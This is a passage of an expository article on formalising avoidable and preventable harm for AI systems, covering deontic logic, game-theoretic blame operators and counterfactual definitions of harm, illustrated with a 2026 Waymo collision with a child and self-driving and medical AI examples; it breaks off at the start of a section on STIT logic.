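# Formalising avoidable and preventable harm for AI systems

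## Harm, obligation and what an agent could have done

People who judge an accident, a crime or a medical error usually ask whether anyone could have prevented it. Three fields help formalise this question. Deontic logic covers obligation, permission and prohibition, the logic of agency covers what it means for someone to bring something about, and game theory describes what agents can achieve when the result depends on all of them. An AI system that drives a car or comments on somebody's conduct needs a theory of this kind to separate the harms an agent could have prevented from those it could not.

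A crash in California shows why the distinction matters. At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and quickly crossed the road from behind a large SUV, into the path of the Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released this account on March 3.

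Waymo defended the car's response in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). According to the company, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard, and was moving at under 6 mph when it hit her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation hits her at about 14 mph. Both figures are the company's own, and the girl is hit in both cases. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the collision was less severe than it would have been with a human driver, and a weaker claim that a good human driver, starting from the same speed and the same moment, would also have hit her.

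In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into how the car behaved before it braked. The investigation concerns whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with children about. A car that approaches more slowly has more room to stop, so the collision could have been preventable even if Waymo is right about the braking.

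Settling this kind of dispute formally requires specifying a harm, a set of options and a norm, and all three are unclear in the Santa Monica case.

- **The harm.** Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) relayed a police statement in which first responders reported no injuries, whereas the NTSB records minor ones. If the harm is any contact at all, neither the Waymo car nor the modelled human avoided it. If it is an impact above 10 mph, the car avoided it and the modelled human did not.
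- **The options.** Braking at the last moment is one option and driving down the street at 10 mph is another. Which of them count depends on the moment from which one starts.
- **The norm.** The crash happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in under two seconds. Keeping to the posted limit and exercising appropriate caution are different standards, and a driver can meet one without the other.

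### Possible worlds

Logicians have worked longest on the norm, and they built their theory of it on an older theory of necessity. Its basic device is the possible world: a complete way that things could be, with every detail fixed. In one possible world the Waymo car stops short of the girl, and in another she stays on the kerb. A proposition *p* is necessary, written □*p*, if it is true in every world that is possible relative to the actual one. It is possible, written ◇*p*, if it is true in at least one. Either notion defines the other, since *p* is possible exactly when its negation is not necessary: ◇*p* = ¬□¬*p*. (The sign ¬ stands for "not", → for "if … then", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or".)

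Obligation and permission follow the same pattern as necessity and possibility. What is obligatory holds in every acceptable world, and what is permissible holds in at least one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers had drawn this analogy by the tenth century, and European thinkers before the fourteenth. The analogy fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but many obligatory things never happen when people violate their obligations. A logic of obligation must therefore drop the principle that □*p* implies *p*.

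### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established deontic logic as an active field in 1951, and standard deontic logic (SDL) grew out of his proposal. Few specialists now think SDL is adequate, but it remains the benchmark for rival systems.

Its language is that of ordinary propositional logic with one extra operator, O. If *p* is a sentence then so is O*p*, read "it is obligatory that *p*". Permission and prohibition come in by definition:

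- P*p* = ¬O¬*p* (*p* is permissible if its negation is not obligatory)
- F*p* = O¬*p* (*p* is forbidden if its negation is obligatory)

Permission is thus the dual of obligation, as possibility is the dual of necessity. The axioms and rules are these:

- **Tautologies:** every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)
- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*
- **Modus ponens:** from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
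- **Necessitation:** if *p* is a theorem, then O*p* is a theorem.

We can use K to derive what an obligation requires. Let *h* mean "the car hits the pedestrian" and *b* mean "the car brakes". Suppose it is obligatory that the car does not hit her, O¬*h*, and also obligatory that if the car does not hit her, it brakes, O(¬*h* → *b*). Then, by K and modus ponens, it is obligatory that the car brakes, O*b*.

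D excludes conflicts of obligation, since a proposition and its negation cannot both be obligatory. Given the definition of P, D is equivalent to O*p* → P*p*, so whatever is obligatory is also permissible. But people do make promises that they cannot all keep, and describing such a person in SDL produces a contradiction.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, which are formulas provable without any assumptions about the facts. It is true that the car is in Santa Monica, but this is not a theorem, so necessitation doesn't make it obligatory. The rule does make every tautology obligatory, which is odd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it as mostly a technical convenience. More importantly, necessitation and K together imply that everything that follows logically from an obligatory proposition is also obligatory. If *p* → *q* is a theorem, then by necessitation so is O(*p* → *q*), and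 by K so is O*p* → O*q*. Several of the paradoxes of SDL depend on this result.

The semantics gives the operator its meaning. A model consists of a set of worlds, an assignment of truth or falsity to each basic sentence at each world, and a relation that picks out, for every world *i*, the worlds that are ideal from the standpoint of *i*. In those worlds everything that is obligatory at *i* holds. The relation must be serial, meaning that every world has at least one ideal alternative. Then:

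- O*p* is true at *i* if and only if *p* is true at **every** world that is ideal from the standpoint of *i*.
- P*p* is true at *i* if and only if *p* is true at **some** world that is ideal from the standpoint of *i*.

Seriality makes D true. Suppose O*p* holds at *i*. Then *p* is true at all of *i*'s ideal worlds, and seriality guarantees that there is at least one, say *j*. If O¬*p* also held at *i*, ¬*p* would be true at *j* too, which is impossible because no world contains both a proposition and its negation. Without seriality, a world might have no ideal alternatives, and every proposition would then be vacuously obligatory there. The semantics does not require *i* to be among its own ideal worlds, so O¬*h* can be true in a world where the car hits the pedestrian.

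### A game with a car and a pedestrian

Describing options requires a different kind of structure. The one in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) consists of a set of agents, the actions open to them, the possible outcomes, and a list of plays, each of which pairs all the agents' actions with the resulting outcome. The smallest useful example has two agents with two actions each. A car either brakes or continues, a pedestrian either waits or crosses, and they choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice.

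| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car brakes** | no harm | no harm |
| **Car continues** | no harm | harm |

The car chooses the row and the pedestrian chooses the column. Both cells in the top row are safe, so the car can guarantee safety by braking, whatever the pedestrian does. The pedestrian can also guarantee safety by not crossing, because both cells in the left-hand column are safe. Neither can bring about the harm alone, since it occurs only if the car continues and the pedestrian crosses.

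A strategy for preventing harm (in a game with one move, a strategy is just an action) has to guarantee safety whatever the other agents do. A car that continues may well end up in a safe cell, but only if the pedestrian happens to wait, and then the safety is due to her or to luck.

SDL can partly describe the same situation. We can treat the four cells as worlds and stipulate that the three safe ones are ideal from the standpoint of each. Let *w* mean "the pedestrian waits". O¬*h* is true, as it should be, and so is O(*b* ∨ *w*), because in every safe cell the car brakes or the pedestrian waits. But O*b* is false, because in one ideal world the car continues and the pedestrian waits, and O*w* is false, because in another the car brakes and the pedestrian crosses. P¬*b* and P¬*w* are therefore both true, while P(¬*b* ∧ ¬*w*) is false. It is permissible that the car continues and permissible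 that the pedestrian crosses, but not that both happen. These results are consistent, but the people who program the car cannot use them to decide whether it should brake.

More detail about which worlds are ideal would not close the gap. If a passenger controlled the brake instead of the driving software, and nothing else in the example changed, the four worlds would be the same, the same three would be ideal, and every formula of SDL would keep its truth value. Yet the software could have prevented the harm in the original game and cannot in the altered one, so no formula of SDL expresses who was able to prevent the harm. SDL sorts worlds into ideal and not ideal but does not represent who could have reached which world.

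Horty (2001) argued in *Agency and deontic logic* that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what it ought to be that the agent does. If so, it is a mistake to add an operator for "the agent brings it about that" and then equate the two. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, someone with $5 can keep it or gamble it, and a gamble either wins another $5 or loses everything. If worlds with more money are better and the ideal worlds are the best ones, then the agent gambles and wins in every ideal world, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. Hardly anyone would conclude that the agent ought to gamble, because choosing to gamble does not ensure a win.

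The car's case is similar but more troubling. If we rank the four cells by safety and then by how little the car is delayed, the best is the one in which the car continues and the pedestrian waits. It would follow that the car ought to continue, although continuing is the only action open to it that can end in harm. Critics of Horty have replied that very similar problems arise in examples without any agency, which would mean that the mistake is to look only at the best worlds. On either diagnosis, a theory of what the car ought to do has to consider every possible outcome of each of its actions, as listed in the rows of the table.

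### Avoidable and preventable

Avoidable harm and preventable harm are different notions, and the same event can count as one but not the other. People use the two words almost interchangeably in everyday English and in much of the technical literature.

A harm is **avoidable** for an agent if, from the present state, the agent has a strategy that guarantees the harm will not happen. A driver or a planning algorithm needs this forward-looking notion, while investigators and courts need a backward-looking one. A harm is **preventable** if it has happened and the agent earlier had a strategy that would have guaranteed that it did not happen.

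In the game, before anybody moves, the harm is avoidable for each of the car and the pedestrian. Once the car has continued and the pedestrian has crossed, the harm is avoidable for neither, but it was preventable by each. If the car continues and the pedestrian waits, no harm occurs, so there is none to classify as preventable. Any criticism of the car for this near miss has to be based on the state before the choice, when the car could have guaranteed safety but didn't.

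The literature on obligation contains a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* gives the example of a person who owes $10 tonight and has just gambled away his last dime. He cannot pay, yet he seems obligated to. Thomason proposed in 1981 that such statements of obligation belong to a judgmental context rather than a deliberative one. In a deliberative context we consider the options still open, while in a judgmental context we compare the present with the best options that used to be open and no longer are. The debtor can no longer avoid defaulting tonight, but he could have prevented it this afternoon.

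The crash in Santa Monica fits this pattern, by Waymo's account. By the time the girl came into view, contact was no longer avoidable, at least by braking. Whether it was preventable depends on how far back one looks. A few seconds earlier, the car had completed a drop-off in front of the school and turned left into the street where the crash happened, and a slower approach from there may have been enough to prevent it. At the start of the morning, the crash was trivially preventable, since the car could have stayed in its depot. Almost every harm is preventable from some early enough point, so a useful test needs a defensible starting point.

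The principle of alternative possibilities connects preventability with blame by holding that an agent is responsible for what it did only if it could have done something else. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1969 formulation most later writers quote, also discussed its limits, including coercion. The principle can be formalised in more than one way. "Only if" states a necessary condition, so an agent might have had an alternative and still not deserve blame. Naumov and Tao turn the principle into a definition, under which a group of agents is to blame for an outcome whenever the outcome occurred and the group had a strategy to prevent it. By that definition, the car and the pedestrian are each to blame for the collision, and so are the two as a group. Some readers will find this too harsh on the pedestrian, particularly if she is a child.

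Reaching a verdict on such a case requires several steps in order. The first is to define the harm, because nobody can fill in the cells of the table without knowing what counts as harm. The second is to test whether the harm was preventable, which shows who had a strategy to prevent it and from what moment. Obligations and permissions come third, because nobody could follow a duty to do what no available strategy achieves. The resulting norms then need to be checked against the known paradoxes, in which plausible premises yield absurd duties. The remaining steps are to compute the results in games with far more than four cells, and then to apply the method to systems that drive on public roads or judge what others have done.

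## Stating which outcome counts as harm

There are two ways to state a harm. One is to name an event in advance, such as a collision or a death. The other is to compare how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and count any shortfall as harm. The car and pedestrian game used a named event, so filling in its table required no theory of harm.

Named events are easy to work with because anyone who knows the outcome can tell whether the event happened, and engineers can agree on a list of them before a system goes into service. An event is also a proposition, so it can appear in a logical formula, as *h* does.

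But a list of bad events misses some harms. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of someone stealing half of a lottery winner's jackpot. Having half a jackpot is hardly a bad state, but the theft still harmed the winner. In the paper's main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so if the named harm is death, the two are equally harmful. Yet only treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. To see this difference, we have to compare each death with what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

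### Worse off than without the act

Philosophers call the simplest such comparison the counterfactual comparative account. An act harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, break this down into three conditions. Let *X* be a variable for the act, *O* a variable for the outcome, and *u* the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. Then *X* = *x* harms the person if there are an alternative act *x′* and outcomes *o* and *o′* such that:

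- C1: *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* are what actually happened.
- C2: If *X* had been *x′*, *O* would have been *o′*.
- C3: *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*).

The account fails in cases of pre-emption, where a second cause would have done the same damage. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off, C3 fails, and the heart attack does not count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues also describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. Under the account the drone did the refugees no harm, which few people would accept.

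It also doesn't distinguish harming someone from not helping them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so C1 to C3 all hold and Batman counts as having harmed him. By the same reasoning, everyone else who could have bought Robin golf clubs and didn't has also harmed him.

### A default utility and a contrast

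Beckers and colleagues first published their own definition of harm in 2022. They build it on a causal model, which consists of variables and, for each variable that the model explains, an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. To find out what would have happened if *X* had been *x′*, we delete the equation for *X*, set *X* to *x′* and solve the remaining equations. One variable, *O*, stands for the whole outcome. The model also includes a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility *d*, against which we judge how the person fared.

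The act *X* = *x*, with actual outcome *o*, harms the person if H1 and H2 hold for some alternative *x′*. It strictly harms them if H3 holds as well:

- H1: *u*(*o*) < *d*. The person ends up below the default.
- H2: For some outcome *o′* with *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*), the fact that *X* was *x* rather than *x′* caused *O* to be *o* rather than *o′*.
- H3: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o″*), where *o″* is the outcome that *x′* would really have produced.

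"Caused" in H2 has a technical meaning. The act and the outcome must both have happened, and the cause must contain no irrelevant parts. Most importantly, switching from *x* to *x′* must yield *o′* when we hold some of the other variables fixed at their actual values. If we hold none fixed, this is the ordinary "but for" test that C1 and C2 express.

Holding variables fixed solves the problem of pre-emption. Batman died of a heart attack before the cannonball could kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

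Batman does not harm Robin by not giving him golf clubs. Robin is not entitled to expect a set, so the default is the utility of having none, and H1 fails. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues treat tipping in the same way. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, whose income depends on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both countries, in which case only the default differs.

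H2 includes a contrast because the default is sometimes unattainable. For some diseases, surgery gives only temporary relief. A patient whose operation succeeds is still below the default of being alive and healthy, so a definition with H1 alone might count the surgeon as having caused harm. But this case does not meet H2, because no alternative would have produced a better outcome.

### The car and the safety fence

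The main worked example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* involves a self-driving car on a highway. The car detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit within 8 seconds. The design standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the system does not alert him. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt. If the system had done nothing, the collision would have hurt him much more.

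Let *C* = 1 mean that there is a stationary car ahead, *F* = 1 that the system steers for the fence, *FH* = 1 that Bob's car hits the fence and *CH* = 1 that it hits the stationary car. The equations are *F* = *C*, *FH* = *F* and *CH* = *C* ∧ ¬*FH*, so Bob's car hits the stationary one only if it has not already hit the fence. The outcome *O*, which is also Bob's utility, is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car. In the actual case, *C* = *F* = *FH* = 1, *CH* = 0 and *O* = 0.5.

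If the default is that Bob is unhurt, then *d* = 1, and H1 holds because 0.5 < 1. To test H2, we change *F* to 0 and hold *CH* at its actual value of 0. Bob then hits neither the fence nor the car, so *O* = 1. Steering into the fence therefore caused him to be hurt rather than unhurt, so H2 holds and the system harmed him. To test H3, we change *F* to 0 and hold nothing fixed. *CH* then becomes 1 and *O* falls to 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails. The system harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

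Bob disagrees, claiming that he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. We represent his claim by giving *F* a third value, 2, for alerting him. If he is right, *F* = 2 would have produced *O* = 1, H3 holds for that alternative, and the system strictly harmed him. The formal analysis narrows the dispute to whether alerting him belongs among the options and what would have happened if the system had alerted him. It cannot determine whether he could have swerved in time.

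A second dispute concerns the default. A hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. The family compares the death with that outcome. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under it. Beckers and colleagues model this as a disagreement about the default *d* and offer no general method for settling it.

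### Measuring harm by a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the simple counterfactual account and turn it into a quantity. They compare the agent's action *a* with a default action *ā*, such as giving no treatment. If the action led to outcome *y*, the harm it did is

h(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y\** | *a*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *y\**) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y\** that the default action might have produced. (The full formula also conditions on the background circumstances, and uses an integral where outcomes are continuous.) P is the probability that the default would have led to *y\**, given what we know actually happened. The second factor is the utility lost by comparison, and the max sets it to zero wherever the default would have been no better. Swapping the two utilities gives the corresponding measure of benefit.

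We can apply this to the two treatments by giving survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, because it cures 80% of the half who would have died. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, but one that also subtracts even a small multiple of the expected harm chooses treatment 1.

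The effect can be large in less artificial cases. Richens and colleagues applied the measure to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that most reduces symptoms, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the treatment effect. They also proved that an objective which depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome cannot be safe everywhere. Under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will cause an agent maximising that objective to do needless harm, even if it retrains. They did not show that such a change is likely.

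Survival rates alone don't determine the expected harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Suppose we know only that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. The 20% who die under treatment might all have died without it too, or they might all have lived, so the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Narrowing that range requires a causal model of how the treatment works.

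*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) extends this problem to the beliefs of AI systems. It defines the counterfactual harm gap as the harm that an AI expects from a decision, according to its own internal model of the world, relative to a baseline decision. Even assuming that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it, its behaviour and the results determine the harm gap only to within a range. The survival figures could be identical for an AI that prescribed treatment 1 and one that prescribed treatment 2 knowing fully how it works. The result is mathematical and involves no tests on actual models, but it is a reason not to infer from a good record that a system expects to do no harm.

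*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers et al., 2022) argues that adding up each person's expected harm can give unacceptable answers when a policy affects many people. For example, the total is the same whether one person is certain to die or a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, but many people would not treat those policies as equivalent.

### Default utility or default action

The two groups have criticised each other's definitions in successive papers. Beckers and colleagues object that, on Richens and colleagues' measure, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm, because the action is compared with itself. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug clearly harms a patient who has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. To find out whether the drug itself did harm,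 the default is no treatment, whatever the guidelines recommend. Beckers and colleagues answer that without a rule for choosing defaults, the original question of whether the doctor did harm has no answer. This complaint is fair, but Beckers and colleagues also have no rule for choosing the default utility in their own definition.

Pre-emption is a bigger problem for Richens and colleagues, because their basic formula has the same flaw as the simple account. They therefore add a version that counts only some of the causal paths from act to outcome. They consider two cases with the same causal model. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops another thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They count only the direct path in the theft, which makes it harmful, and all the paths in the shooting, which makes it harmless. Both verdicts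 are plausible, but Richens and colleagues chose the paths to fit them, and Beckers and colleagues criticise the freedom to do this.

The best counterexample on the other side involves a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to save him but doesn't, and an enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had gone in, a different sharpshooter would have shot the soldier dead instead. The definition by Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it lets us hold fixed that the other sharpshooter did not fire, and then the rescue succeeds. H3 does not block this verdict, because the alternative outcome is equally bad, not worse. Beckers and colleagues accept that such cases are a problem for theories of causation in general, and set the problem aside.

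Part of the dispute is about what the word "harm" means. Suppose Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, and Robin is then robbed by a thief who would have fled at the sight of a club. Richens and colleagues say Batman failed to benefit Robin but did not harm him, because he owed Robin nothing. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm, but add that the term implies no blame, since a forest fire can also do harm. Their usage suits a method that settles blame later. The measure by Richens and colleagues is more convenient for an agent choosing among risky actions, because it gives a number to minimise and works with continuous quantities such as doses.

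### How the choice changes the verdict

A system can cause harm without being able to prevent it, as the fence case shows. When its only options were doing nothing and hitting the fence, the system harmed Bob under H1 and H2, although he would have been hurt either way. A test of preventability therefore needs its own statement of the harm. H1 can provide one, namely the event that the outcome's utility is below *d*. Lowering *d* makes this event narrower.

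Suppose now that the system had done nothing and Bob had hit the stationary car. Whether the harm was preventable by the system depends both on the threshold and on the options:

| Harm | Do nothing or hit the fence | Alerting Bob is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Any injury (utility below 1)** | not preventable | preventable, if Bob is right about his driving |
| **Severe injury (utility below 0.5)** | preventable | preventable |

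In the first column, the system could not have prevented the injury, but it could have prevented the injury from getting worse. The same distinction applies to deaths. For example, a hospital might never offer a patient with a fatal disease an operation that is certain to give them one more year of life. (Real operations can fail, so they need a test that allows for probability.) If the harm is death from the disease, no strategy would have prevented it, and the test clears the hospital. If the harm is death within the year, the hospital could have prevented it by operating. An investigator who tests only for death will miss the lost year, so it is safer to state the harm at several levels of severity and test each separately.

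## Testing whether an agent could have prevented the harm

Once we have stated the harm as a proposition, we can ask who had a strategy to prevent it. Naumov and Tao formalise this question with a logical operator, B, which they define for games with a single move.

### The operator B

Their games have the same structure as the game with the car and the pedestrian. Each has a non-empty set of actions Δ, a set of outcomes Ω, and a set of plays P. A play is a pair (δ, ω), where δ gives every agent an action and ω is an outcome. The full definition adds a function π that maps each basic sentence to the set of plays on which it is true.

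Sentences are true or false on plays, so they can describe both what people did and the outcome. The set of plays P may pair the same actions with several outcomes, which lets the game include chance. It may also pair some actions with no outcome, to represent a system that halts early. But if an agent had an action that appeared in no play, that agent would count as able to prevent everything, even logical truths, so anyone testing for harm should give every combination of actions at least one play.

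The formula Nφ means that φ is true on every play. The formula B<sub>C</sub>φ, read "coalition C is blamable for φ", is true on a play if and only if:

1. φ is true on that play, and
2. the members of C have a joint action *s* such that φ is false on every play in which they perform *s*.

The second condition requires a guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do, even with bad luck. So when φ describes a harm, B<sub>C</sub>φ formalises "the harm was preventable by C".

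Naumov and Tao apply this to a shooting in Muscoy, California, in July 2018. A four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed a two-year-old girl, his cousin, and police arrested the girl's grandfather for possessing a firearm as a felon and for child endangerment. The only agent in the model is the grandfather, *g*, who can either hide the gun or expose it. There are three plays, because an exposed gun may or may not lead to a death. Let *d* mean "the girl dies" and *e* mean "the gun is exposed".

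| Play | *d* | *e* | B<sub>g</sub>*d* | B<sub>g</sub>*e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **hide, alive** | false | false | false | false |
| **expose, alive** | false | true | false | true |
| **expose, dead** | true | true | true | true |

The girl dies on the last play and lives on the only play where he hides the gun, so he is blamable for her death even though he never intended it. On the middle play he is just as careless but nobody dies, so he is blamable for leaving the gun out but not for a death. To criticise a near miss with this operator, we have to name the risky conduct itself as the thing he should have prevented.

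### Axioms for blame

Naumov and Tao also give axioms from which we can derive facts about blame without listing plays. N behaves like the □ of necessity, and B<sub>C</sub>φ implies φ, since nobody is blamable for what did not happen. The other axioms for B are these:

- **None to Blame:** ¬B<sub>∅</sub>φ. A coalition with no members is never blamable, because it has no means of preventing anything.
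- **Monotonicity:** B<sub>C</sub>φ → B<sub>D</sub>φ, if every member of C belongs to D. The larger group can always use the smaller group's strategy.
- **Joint Responsibility:** ¬N¬B<sub>C</sub>φ ∧ ¬N¬B<sub>D</sub>ψ → (φ ∨ ψ → B<sub>C∪D</sub>(φ ∨ ψ)), if C and D have no members in common. Suppose C is blamable for φ on some play, and D for ψ on some play, perhaps a different one. Then the two coalitions together are blamable for "φ or ψ" whenever it is true, because C could have blocked φ while D blocked ψ.
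- **Blame for Cause:** N(φ → ψ) → (B<sub>C</sub>ψ → (φ → B<sub>C</sub>φ)). If φ never happens without ψ, a coalition that is blamable for ψ is also blamable for φ when φ happens.
- **Fairness:** B<sub>C</sub>φ → N(φ → B<sub>C</sub>φ). A coalition that is blamable for φ on one play is blamable for it on every play where φ is true.

The Blame for Cause axiom fits the shooting well. The girl dies only if the gun is exposed, and the grandfather is blamable for exposing it, so if she dies he is blamable for that too. The axiom's name is slightly misleading, since N(φ → ψ) means only that φ never occurs without ψ. Here φ is the girl's death and ψ is the exposure of the gun, which happens first.

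Monotonicity has the odd consequence that if the grandfather is blamable, so is the group made up of him and a stranger in another city. According to *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026), the general notion of group responsibility excludes people like the stranger by adding a minimality condition, which requires that no smaller part of the group could have prevented the outcome.

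The axioms imply that a coalition which is blamable for φ is also blamable for being blamable for φ. The proof is short:

1. B<sub>C</sub>φ → φ, because blame implies truth.
2. N(B<sub>C</sub>φ → φ), by necessitation, which works for N as it does for O in SDL.
3. N(B<sub>C</sub>φ → φ) → (B<sub>C</sub>φ → (B<sub>C</sub>φ → B<sub>C</sub>B<sub>C</sub>φ)). This is Blame for Cause with B<sub>C</sub>φ in place of φ, and φ in place of ψ.
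4. B<sub>C</sub>φ → (B<sub>C</sub>φ → B<sub>C</sub>B<sub>C</sub>φ), from 2 and 3 by modus ponens.
5. B<sub>C</sub>φ → B<sub>C</sub>B<sub>C</sub>φ, since 4 merely states the same condition twice.

The converse follows from step 1, so the two formulas are equivalent, and adding more B's doesn't change the meaning. In the example, hiding the gun would have prevented both the girl's death and the grandfather's blame for it.

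Naumov and Tao prove that the system is sound, which means that every theorem is true on every play of every game. They also prove that it is strongly complete, which means that if a formula does not follow from a set of premises by the axioms, some game has a play on which all the premises are true and the formula is false. They construct this game by letting each agent's action be a "veto" on a formula and defining the plays so that a formula fails when every member of a coalition able to block it vetoes it. Together, the two results mean that the formulas derivable from the axioms are exactly the general laws about B and N. Neither result shows whether B is a good account of blame, because both concern only whether the axioms match the definition.

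### Guarantees and difference-making

Under Fairness, whether a coalition is blamable for a harm that has happened depends on the game, not on what the other agents did in it. Yet people often reason from what the others did, as when a driver says after a crash, "If I had gone the other way, we would have missed each other."

Suppose two drivers, Ana and Ben, meet head-on in the middle of a narrow road. They cannot stop in time, so each must swerve north or south without knowing what the other will do. They collide only if both swerve to the same side.

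| | Ben swerves north | Ben swerves south |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana swerves north** | collision | no harm |
| **Ana swerves south** | no harm | collision |

Ana and Ben both swerve north and collide. If either had swerved south while the other still went north, they would have missed each other, so the collision depended on each of their choices. But neither could guarantee a miss alone, since each row and each column contains a collision. B is therefore false for Ana and for Ben individually, but true for them as a coalition.

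We can define difference-making by changing one clause of B. An agent made the difference to φ if φ is true and the agent had another action such that φ is false on every play in which the agent performs that action *and everyone else acts as they actually did*. In a one-move game, an agent who could have guaranteed safety always made the difference to the harm, because an action that prevents the harm whatever the others do also prevents it given what they actually did. But an agent can make the difference without having been able to guarantee safety, as in the example of the swerving drivers.

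In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) draw a related distinction between causal and strategic responsibility. Their example is matching pennies, in which two players independently choose heads or tails. If their choices differ, either player could have prevented this by choosing the other side, but neither was in a position to know that. Both players are therefore causally but not strategically responsible for the mismatch. Baier and colleagues also prove that their notion of causal responsibility coincides with the "but for" test of causation.

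With more than one move, "given what the others did" becomes ambiguous. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes a car with an inattentive driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The detector signals an obstacle, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. If we remove the signal but keep the assistant's braking fixed, there is still no collision, so the detector seems irrelevant. If we instead keep fixed how the assistant responds to signals, it does not brake and the car hits the obstacle. The paper takes the second approach. It translates a causal model into a game and proves that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy to avoid that outcome, provided that all the other agents behave as the causal model prescribes, a condition that B drops.

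Different tests can be reasonable for different agents in the same game. In *Blameworthiness in Security Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) consider a defender who commits to a patrol schedule and an attacker who observes the schedule before choosing a target. They judge the defender by what the defender could have guaranteed, and the attacker by what the attacker could have achieved against the schedule the defender chose. In their example, the defender divides the patrols equally between two airport terminals. The attacker strikes Terminal 2 for an expected payoff of 60, when striking Terminal 1 would have brought 98. The people who planned the attack can blame the attacker for getting less than 98, but not for getting less than 143, which was possible only against a different schedule. Fairness holds for the defender in these games but not for the attacker, who may have a good reply to one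 schedule and none to another.

Neither Ana nor Ben knew the other's choice in advance, so saying that either could have prevented the collision would mean criticising a driver for guessing wrong. A harm therefore counts as preventable here only if the agent had an action that guaranteed its prevention, and difference-making remains a test of causation. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) likewise interprets "could have done otherwise" as having an action that guarantees prevention.

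### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Both tests clear some people who look plainly guilty. Baier and colleagues imagine two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, neither knowing about the other. If either bullet is enough to kill, each assassin makes the death certain by shooting, but neither makes the difference, and neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival by holding fire.

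STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", describes this kind of agency. In its deliberative version, which John Horty and Nuel Belnap studied in 1995, an agent *a* sees to φ on a play, written S<sub>a</sub>φ, if two conditions hold:
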